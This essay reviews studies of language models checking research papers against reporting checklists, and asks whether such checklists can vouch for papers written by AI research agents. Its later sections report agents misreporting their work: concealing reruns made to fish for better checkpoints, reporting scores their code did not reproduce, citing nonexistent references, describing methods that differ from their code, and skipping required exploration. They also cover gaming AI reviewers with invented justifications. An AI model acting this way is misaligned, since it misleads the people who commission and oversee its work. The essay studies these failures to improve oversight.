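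A reporting checklist gives a model specific items to look for, which is an advantage over a general request to find gaps. But Fox and colleagues' models also had the transcript, so they could identify which facts should be in the note. A model that reads only a trial report can use the checklist to see that the paper should describe how staff concealed the allocation, but it has no separate record of what the staff did.

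Models also differ in how readily they accept an answer. Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, compared ten models on ten systematic reviews that people had already rated. Overall accuracy ranged from 71% to 83%. GPT-4o recognised 97% of the reported items but caught only 34% of the missing ones, while GPT-5 recognised 77% and caught 86%. The median review in their full collection met 28 of 41 items in its main text. For a review like that, these rates would give roughly the following results:

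| Model | Missing items caught (of 13) | Reported items wrongly flagged (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 11 | 6 |

GPT-4o would miss most of the gaps. With GPT-5, authors would get 17 requests, six of them for information already in the paper. Someone would have to filter out the unnecessary requests, or authors might start to ignore the requests altogether.

A model can also score well overall but fail completely on particular items. Kataoka and colleagues ran another model, Qwen3-Max, on 120 reviews, and it was 78% accurate. But on 14 items, it passed every review that the human raters had failed. One of these items covered how authors tabulated or displayed their results, which 92 of the reviews did not adequately report.

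### Three models and the same twenty trials

If models differ in strictness, a paper's score depends on which model checks it. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) tested three models with the same instructions on the same 20 immunology trials, published in 2015 and 2016. For each of 37 items, the models gave a paper one point for full reporting and half a point for partial reporting.

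| Model | Average score | Papers scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8% | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.7% | 0 of 20 |

They measured agreement on individual items with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.31, between ChatGPT and Claude, to 0.49, between Claude and Gemini. The models agreed almost completely on whether a paper gave its background and objectives. They disagreed most on whether it reported why the trial ended, whether blinded treatments were similar, how many participants the investigators lost or excluded, what additional analyses they ran, and how widely the results apply. These items call for more judgement, and some matter for risk of bias. Srinivasan and colleagues reported that only 1.6% of trials discussed how widely their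 results apply, but that figure probably depends heavily on the choice of model.

The study had no human ratings, so it cannot show which model was most accurate. Tsybulnik and colleagues also scored inapplicable items as zero. If four of the 37 items did not apply to a trial, even a perfect report would score 89% and miss the 90% threshold. This rule may also have widened the gap between the models. They disagreed most on the item on why the trial ended. If a trial ran to its planned end, a model could reasonably treat that item as satisfied, inapplicable or missing. Stronger models than these three were available when the study appeared in September 2026.

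Unclear wording causes some of the disagreement between language models and human raters. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) tested five language models with a checklist for studies that group people by how they change over time. On the item about whether a paper included a plot for every statistical model the researchers had tried, the language models and human raters agreed only about 10% of the time. The language models tended to answer yes if they found one plot, whereas the human raters required all of them.

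Van der Kuil and colleagues then split some items, made others more specific and dropped four. On the same 38 studies, agreement between the models and the human raters rose from a kappa of 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73. Part of this gain must come from dropping difficult items, but clearer questions probably helped too. The CONSORT group has reworded its own items for similar reasons.

Human raters disagree too, which limits how well any model can score. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 41 trials of medical AI systems, using the 11 items that the CONSORT-AI extension adds for such trials. The best model, a version of GPT-4, matched the ratings in a published review 86.5% of the time and Luo and colleagues' own ratings 81.6% of the time. Kappa between the two sets of human ratings was 0.65.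 The six models did worst on whether the paper stated which input data the AI system would accept or exclude, with an average match of 48.8%.

### Newer models

Tests from 2026 with newer models give better results, though on few papers. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with five human reviewers and with the STROBE forms that authors had completed for 17 rheumatology papers. Overall agreement was 85%. The models agreed perfectly with the people on items such as the background, objectives and summary of results. Gemini and the senior reviewer agreed less often than chance would predict on how the researchers dealt with participants lost to follow-up. Bilgin and colleagues suspect that the models looked for an explicit statement, while an experienced reader could work out the answer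 from a table or flow chart.

On one item, the models were closer to the senior reviewer than the authors were. The item is whether the paper describes sensitivity analyses, which test whether a result holds under different assumptions. The authors and the junior reviewers largely agreed, but the senior reviewer and the models apparently applied a stricter standard. A model might therefore help an editor find boxes that authors should not have ticked, although one item in 17 papers is weak evidence.

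Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, tested seven more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models checked ten papers on brain organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory) against 23 reporting criteria. Two reviewers with doctoral-level training gave the same answer 79.1% of the time. The models agreed with either reviewer 81.1% of the time on average, so on this task they agreed with a human expert about as often as another expert did.

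Romanov and colleagues ran each model five times and took the majority answer. This answer matched the reviewers' in 89.2% of the cases where the two reviewers agreed with each other. A majority vote among five different models matched in 93.3%. When all five runs of a model gave the same answer, it was right 93.2% of the time, compared with 55.2% when they split three to two. An editor could therefore accept the unanimous answers and have a person check the others.

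These results leave out the cases on which the reviewers disagreed, which are probably the hardest. The researchers also chose papers that contained most of the features on the list, so the test had fewer omissions than a typical sample might. One of the ten papers was a concept paper, but only Claude Opus 4.7 pointed this out, while the other models filled in the checklist. The team could not test Claude Opus 5, which was already available, because of usage limits.

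In a separate test, the same team used models to extract measurements from older papers. Two of the papers existed only as scanned images, and converting them to text corrupted some numbers. Unfamiliar terms in papers from the 1980s also caused errors. If GPT-4o mini made similar errors on old trial reports, part of the rise in adherence since 1990 could come from the model reading newer papers more accurately.

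### An assistant for authors

All these tests used published papers, but at the 2024 NeurIPS conference authors could try an assistant based on GPT-4 before submitting. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. For each of the 15 questions on the conference's form, the assistant received the paper and the author's answer and justification. It then commented on them and decided whether they needed improvement. Only the authors saw the results.

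Authors submitted papers to the assistant 234 times, sometimes resubmitting the same paper. Every submission received requests for improvement on at least eight of the 15 questions, and over half received them on 12 or more. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, over 70% found it useful, and a similar share planned to revise their paper or their answers. Their expectations had been even higher before they used it. Among 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 reported inaccuracies, often because the assistant had missed something in the paper, and 14 called it too strict. The survey did not ask about individual questions, so the share of inaccurate comments is unknown.

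The experiment had no control group, so it cannot show that the papers improved. Authors submitted the same paper twice in 40 cases, and in 39 they changed at least one justification. More than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. The assistant's rating improved for 13% of the answers with a new justification and got worse for 5%. When authors changed neither the answer nor the justification, the rating still changed 19% of the time, either because the paper had changed or because the assistant was inconsistent.

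Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could raise their ratings without improving the paper. They had another language model rewrite only the justifications, and ratings rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications contained invented details, and the assistant accepted them.

This matters little when only the authors see the result, since they would be fooling themselves. If a conference used the ratings to decide which papers to accept, authors would have a reason to work on the justifications instead of the research. A checker that judged only the paper would prevent that, but authors could still add a false sentence to the paper.

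### Cost and coverage

Automated checking is cheap. In tests by Kataoka and colleagues, a model took between half a minute and five minutes to check a review against the full PRISMA checklist, at a cost of $0.002 to $0.60. At the highest price, checking the 5,000 *PLOS ONE* papers would cost about $3,000. The same work would take about four people a year at Blanco's pace.

At that price, a journal could check every submission and check it again after revision to catch the many requests that authors leave unmet. Researchers can also audit a whole literature instead of a small sample. As in audits by people, comparisons are more reliable than the percentages themselves, provided the same rater is used throughout. None of these studies randomised manuscripts to an automated check, so it is unknown how much such a check would improve published papers. A list of automated flags might have no more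 effect than the reminders to peer reviewers did.

Software can also complete the form for the author. *RAPID* reads a manuscript and fills in the CONSORT checklist, and its answers were 92% accurate on 50 published trials. This would save authors work and probably prevent some carelessly ticked boxes. But authors might then stop rereading their paper against the checklist, which is one of the few ways the form could lead them to add something.

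In all the tests on research papers, the models checked only the papers' text, so automated checking does not replace outside records such as protocols and registries.

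## What the evidence implies for research reports by AI agents

An AI agent can take a research question, write the code, run the experiments and return a finished paper within days. The person who asked for it then has to decide whether to accept it. A list of required elements makes that decision quick. The person checks that the report includes its methods, the uncertainty of its results and its limitations, and sends it back if anything is missing.

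The same kind of list can serve as a grading rubric, with points for each element. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026) built a rubric for the abstracts of surgical trials, with 14 items adapted from CONSORT and a maximum of 25 points. On blinding, for example, an abstract scores 0 for no information, 1 for a vague statement, 2 for a partial one and 3 for a full one.

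Other rubrics leave more to the grader's judgement. Reviewers for the NeurIPS conference score a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, say whether it adequately addresses its limitations, and give an overall score from 1 to 6. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the NeurIPS review form to grade two papers written by agents. Staff at the research group Epoch AI graded agents on tasks from their own jobs, by the standard they expect of people. Six models tried 11 tasks, which included drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Like a total adherence score, that average doesn't show whether the models fell short on trivial or essential parts of the work.

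### Fuller abstracts of the same trials

Abiola and colleagues used their rubric to test whether a language model could improve published abstracts. They collected 651 surgical trials from 2005 to 2025 and had GPT-4o rewrite each abstract twice, at about 250 and 300 words, using text from the full paper. They instructed the model not to invent anything. GPT-4o then scored the original and rewritten abstracts.

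The originals averaged 9.06 points out of 25 (36%), the shorter rewrites 16.46 (66%) and the longer ones 17.12 (68%). The longer rewrites were no wordier than the originals, so extra length does not explain the gain. Some items changed dramatically:

| Item | Original abstracts, share of available points | 300-word rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Title identifies the trial as randomised | 22.7% | 91.4% |
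| Randomisation and allocation concealment | 13.4% | 61.8% |
| Blinding | 11.4% | 31.8% |
| Harms | 37.3% | 83.6% |
| Trial registration | 24.0% | 62.4% |
| Funding | 1.1% | 38.2% |

Nothing GPT-4o wrote could affect how well the trials had been done, because investigators had already assigned and treated the patients, in some cases two decades earlier. Anyone who took the score as a measure of quality would have concluded that surgical research had greatly improved. Abiola and colleagues warn against this reading, and add that an abstract with a high score could still misrepresent its trial. The process cost about $0.12 per abstract, or roughly $78 for all 651.

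The confidence intervals understate the uncertainty about the size of the gain, because the same model wrote and scored the rewrites. Two experts had checked the model's scores on 20 abstracts and found moderate to good agreement (concordance 0.71, 95% CI 0.44 to 0.86), but those were published abstracts, not the model's own rewrites. Nobody checked the numbers in the rewrites on a large scale.

The result for harms is also puzzling. The score more than doubled, yet the article says in one place that the model received the original abstract and the paper's introduction and methods, where authors don't usually report harms. In another place it says the model received the full text. Perhaps the model earned points for stating that the source gave no information on harms, or perhaps some of the added text was wrong.

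Most of the added information was probably real and useful to readers who see only the abstract. The experiment therefore shows that a report can be made more complete with little effort and without any change in how the study was conducted. It did not test how often a model would fill an item with false information if it had not been told to avoid doing so.

### Two papers that listed their limitations and failed

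In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did the research as well as the writing. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. The first was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by altering its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate computing power for experiments. One of the researchers who wrote the corresponding human paper then graded the agent's paper on the NeurIPS form.

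The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one software bug that the team had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both papers still failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both reviewers had answered yes to the question on limitations. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on the alarm, wrote that it did an excellent job of stating every limitation and sometimes overstated them. Nguyen still gave it the lowest possible score, because the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked the personality traits. The agent had also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words,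 which could make the agent's control over the model look better than it was.

The agents' working process helps explain why the limitations were so thorough. Each agent could send its draft to a second AI reviewer that saw only the paper and the NeurIPS form. Across fifteen rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they could have designed a better experiment, since both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

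The research was poor, even though the agents openly acknowledged its weaknesses in their papers. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Subagents, to which the main agents delegated parts of the work, misreported results five times, and the main agents caught every case.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to another approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They repeated the experiment on the alarm with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, but the original authors did not review the repeat.

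### Reports compared with logs and code

Epoch AI found more misleading reports in a different experiment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After allowing for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

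Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score highly by chance. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's report did not mention them. Both reports described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye write that the reports were not directly untrue. A grader using a checklist would have found a method, a result and an explanation in both reports.

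It is hard to say why Epoch AI's agents misled readers when Kirgis and colleagues' agents did not. Epoch AI's agents had to beat a numerical baseline, so they could benefit from a lucky run, whereas the other agents had to satisfy a reviewer. But the models and instructions also differed.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared more papers with the work behind them. Five automated research systems, all using the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, each worked on the same five computer systems problems three times, producing 75 papers. The researchers reran the submitted code to see whether it produced the reported score, looked up every reference, and had language models judge whether the method in the paper matched the code.

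| System | Reported scores confirmed | References that do not exist | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The described method matched the code in 25 of 60 papers, excluding those by Meng and colleagues' own system, ScientistOne. In one paper, AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 25.39 for code that scored 22.79. The higher number came from a side experiment on a different version of the code.

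Some failures in the table have causes other than a false statement by the agent. Some code from AutoResearchClaw crashed because files were missing when Meng and colleagues reran it, and some scores differed because of random variation. AI Scientist v2 was designed for a different kind of task, so the team advises against comparing its last figure with the others. The team also designed the winning system and the test. Even so, people confirmed all the flagged scores and references by hand, and a paper that describes a different algorithm from the one in its code misleads readers whatever the cause.

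Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found similar gaps in a task about sequences of coloured shapes, which they invented so that no model could know it from training. Two systems sometimes tested their methods on only part of the data, or on data they had made up, without disclosing this in their papers. The systems also tended to choose experiments with strong results on the test data, which researchers should keep aside for one final evaluation. When Luo and colleagues swapped the test results among five candidate experiments and left the other results unchanged, the systems still tended to choose experiments that now had strong test results.

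A paper can describe the chosen experiment completely without showing how the system chose it. Luo and colleagues therefore had a language model look for faults in that choice, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well. Its accuracy was 51% with the paper alone and 74% with all three. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites later figures from the same research of 53.7% and 81.5%. The model had only two possible answers, so both results from the paper alone are little better than guessing.

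*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also cites a study by Beel and colleagues in which four of seven manuscripts by an AI system contained wrong or invented numbers. A reviewer who sees only the text cannot reliably catch these. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an AI reviewer could not tell if a system had invented every experiment on how much each component of a method contributes.

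### Does the evidence on people transfer to agents?

The findings on human researchers seem to support an even more sceptical view of agents. The argument runs as follows:

1. Among people, a complete report is weak evidence of good conduct.
2. The evidence it does give comes largely from the knowledge and effort that a complete report takes, because teams that have both also tend to run better studies.
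3. An agent can fill an item with text at almost no cost, whatever it did in the experiment.
4. Completeness should therefore reveal even less about conduct among agents than among people.

Researchers have measured how reporting relates to study quality in research by people, but mostly in medicine. Reporting scores were only loosely related to methodological quality, and comparisons with protocols showed that some incompletely reported trials were well run. Nobody has measured this relationship for human research in machine learning, where most of the agents in these studies work.

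The explanation in terms of knowledge and effort is an inference. It fits the findings that registered trials had fuller reports and that reviews whose authors used the GRADE system scored better on both reporting and methods. But no study has separated the effort of writing from the skill of doing the research. If the completeness of people's reports is informative for some other reason, completeness might stay just as informative when text takes little effort to produce.

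There is good evidence that agents can produce text easily and at little cost. GPT-4o filled gaps in surgical abstracts for twelve cents each, and a model raised the ratings from the NeurIPS assistant by rewriting only the authors' justifications. Papers with no real research behind them can also convince AI reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes the BadScientist experiment, in which AI reviewers accepted 82% of fabricated papers in the setting where the deception worked best.

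Agents can produce text with little effort, but they do not always include the information that a checklist requires. The system Agent Laboratory did not report its accuracy on the training data in 15 of the 20 runs that Luo and colleagues list. One paper by AI-Researcher contained no numerical scores. Both of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied wrote papers that ran onto a tenth page, although they knew that NeurIPS allows at most nine. Newer agents may be more thorough, particularly if someone returns the report until the checklist is complete, but that is a prediction.

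The conclusion itself is untested. None of these studies scored agents' papers for completeness and then compared the scores with what the agents had done. An invented example shows what the argument predicts. Suppose half of all studies are well conducted, and a reader learns whether the report is complete:

| | Complete reports among good studies | Complete reports among bad studies | Chance the study is good if the report is complete | Chance if it is incomplete |
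|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Agents | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |

With agents, a complete report raises the reader's confidence that the study was conducted well from 50% to only 51%, because almost every report is complete. If agents do behave this way, a completed checklist is almost no evidence of how well the study was conducted.

The study by Meng and colleagues allows a rough comparison with real papers. An automated reviewer scored each paper's clarity from 1 to 4. Papers by DeepScientist and AI-Researcher both averaged 3.1, but the method matched the code in 5 of 15 papers from one system and 12 of 15 from the other. A language model can produce clarity as easily as completeness, and in this study clarity was a poor guide to whether a paper's method matched its code.

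The four systems that Meng and colleagues consider comparable rank in the same order by average soundness score as by the share of papers that matched their code. Some faults are visible in the text. For example, one paper claimed a delay of under a millisecond, but its own table gave 7.9 milliseconds. Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that reading a paper critically can reveal something about the work even if counting the paper's elements cannot.

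### Reasons for more optimism about agents

Agents leave records that human researchers usually do not. To find out how a hospital concealed allocation in a 1995 trial, someone has to find the protocol or call the investigators, who may not remember. An agent's commands, code and results can be logged as it works, and someone can run the code again. Epoch AI found the reruns in transcripts. Luo and colleagues found that the checker they tested was 23 percentage points more accurate when it had the logs and code, and they recommend that journals and conferences require both for research by AI systems.

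The log has to come from the software that runs the agent. A log written by the agent itself is another self-report, much like a checklist that authors fill in about their own paper. Logs also take time to read. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, at least nine people worked on the log analysis for only five runs.

Automated checks reduce that work, but they make many mistakes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested an AI auditor on code for scientific calculations. In a single reading, it flagged 61.7% of the defective items and 19.8% of the correct ones. If one item in ten were defective, only about a quarter of the flagged items would actually be defective. Some of the flags on "correct" items identified real discrepancies between the code and the instructions, so the auditor's true performance may be somewhat better.

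Simpler checks are more reliable but cover less. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a check of whether the functions named in one AI-written report existed in the code, whether the settings matched, and whether the reported scores agreed with the source data. The check found no substantive mismatch, but the paper notes that this kind of check does not replace examining each claim.

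A checklist may also improve an agent's work if the agent has it from the start. ScientistOne, a system built by Meng and colleagues, ties each factual claim to a source, such as a line in the experimental log, while it plans the paper. A later step removes claims that it cannot support. Of 639 numerical claims in its papers, 627 matched the line they cited, and most of the other 12 were false alarms. Requiring a source for each claim is stricter than a checklist item because software can test whether the evidence exists. Even so, one paper described a search guided by a language model when the submitted code used no language model.

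Instructions worked less consistently for Kirgis and colleagues. They told the main agents to double-check their subagents, which probably explains why the five misreported results never reached a paper. But the agents ignored other rules. The team had set aside 48 hours for exploring ideas before writing, unless a subagent judged that the agents had explored enough. One agent settled on its approach after five hours. It had planned to compare three methods but dropped two when the first gave some positive results.

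A checklist received only at the writing stage could also help an agent more than a human author. By the time a journal asks about allocation concealment, the trial has ended. An agent that discovers while writing that it has done too few runs can often do more the same day, if it has money left. The agents in both of the main experiments by Kirgis and colleagues had money left and made little use of it, so this benefit is still only a possibility. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by giving the checklist to half of a group of agents before they start and to the other half only when they write, then comparing the logs. None of the studies described here did this.

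Omissions are still worth noticing. In the invented example, an incomplete report lowers the chance of a good study to 33% for agents, much as it does for people. An agent that could easily have filled in an item but didn't may have had nothing to put there. This is only a hint, though. The surgical abstracts were still missing a third of the available points after rewriting, and some of the missing information may have been in a part of the paper that the model did not see.

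A well-chosen checklist item can also make it harder to mislead by omission. Sol's report did not mention its reruns. If the checklist had required the total number of training runs, including unreported ones, Sol would have had to disclose the reruns, leave the item unanswered, or give a number that did not match the log.

### Results averaged over five runs with error bars

Many checklists for machine learning research ask for repeated runs and a measure of uncertainty, because training involves chance and a single run can score well by luck. Suppose an agent tests a new training method and reports an average accuracy of 75%, against a fixed baseline of 72%, with results "averaged over five runs with error bars". All numbers in this example are invented. A reader can check the quoted statement in four ways, each of which takes more work than the last.

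An item is stated if the report contains the required sentence and the figure has error bars. A language model or even a word search can confirm this in seconds, and a checklist of required elements would normally give full credit for it.

Specific. The reader also needs to know what differed between the runs and what the bars represent. If the five runs scored 71, 73, 74, 76 and 81, the agent could draw any of these:

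| What the bars show | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Standard deviation | 71.2 | 78.8 |
| 95% confidence interval | 70.3 | 79.7 |
| Lowest and highest run | 71 | 81 |

With standard errors, the bar lies entirely above the baseline of 72 and the method looks like a clear success, but the other three bars include 72. Mixed usage is common enough that a single figure can contain two kinds of error display. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of research agents, one panel shades a 95% confidence interval, while error bars elsewhere in the figure show the lowest and highest of three runs. The caption explains both, so readers can interpret them. Even without the caption, the figure would satisfy a checklist item that requires only "error bars", so a better item would require the type of bar, the number of runs and the source of the variation.

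Suppose the checker compares the report with the log and finds eight runs, and the three that the agent left out scored 66, 68 and 69. The average of all eight is 72.25, practically the same as the baseline. The sentence in the report is still literally true, since the agent did average five runs and draw error bars. To catch the problem, the checker has to count every run of that method in the log, because looking only for the five reported runs would confirm them. The checker also has to make sure that the runs used the code described in the paper, since Meng and colleagues found that the two often differed. An agent may have had a good reason to exclude a run, such as a crash, but then the report should give the reason.

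Error bars also have to suit the question. Suppose the agent reported all its runs and labelled the bars correctly. If the runs differed only in their random starting point, the bars show how much chance in training affects the result on that dataset, but not whether the method works on other data, which may be what the person who commissioned the research wants to know. More runs would make the average more precise without answering that question. Someone who understands the subject has to notice the mismatch, because neither the checklist nor the log will necessarily reveal it.

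The agent's paper on detecting loss of accuracy had this kind of problem. The agent developed its alarm mainly on datasets it had altered. On those, the alarm scored 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.60 on data that had changed in the real world, which is the kind of data people would use it on. A reader could not have predicted that drop from error bars around the 0.76, however narrow and accurate they were.
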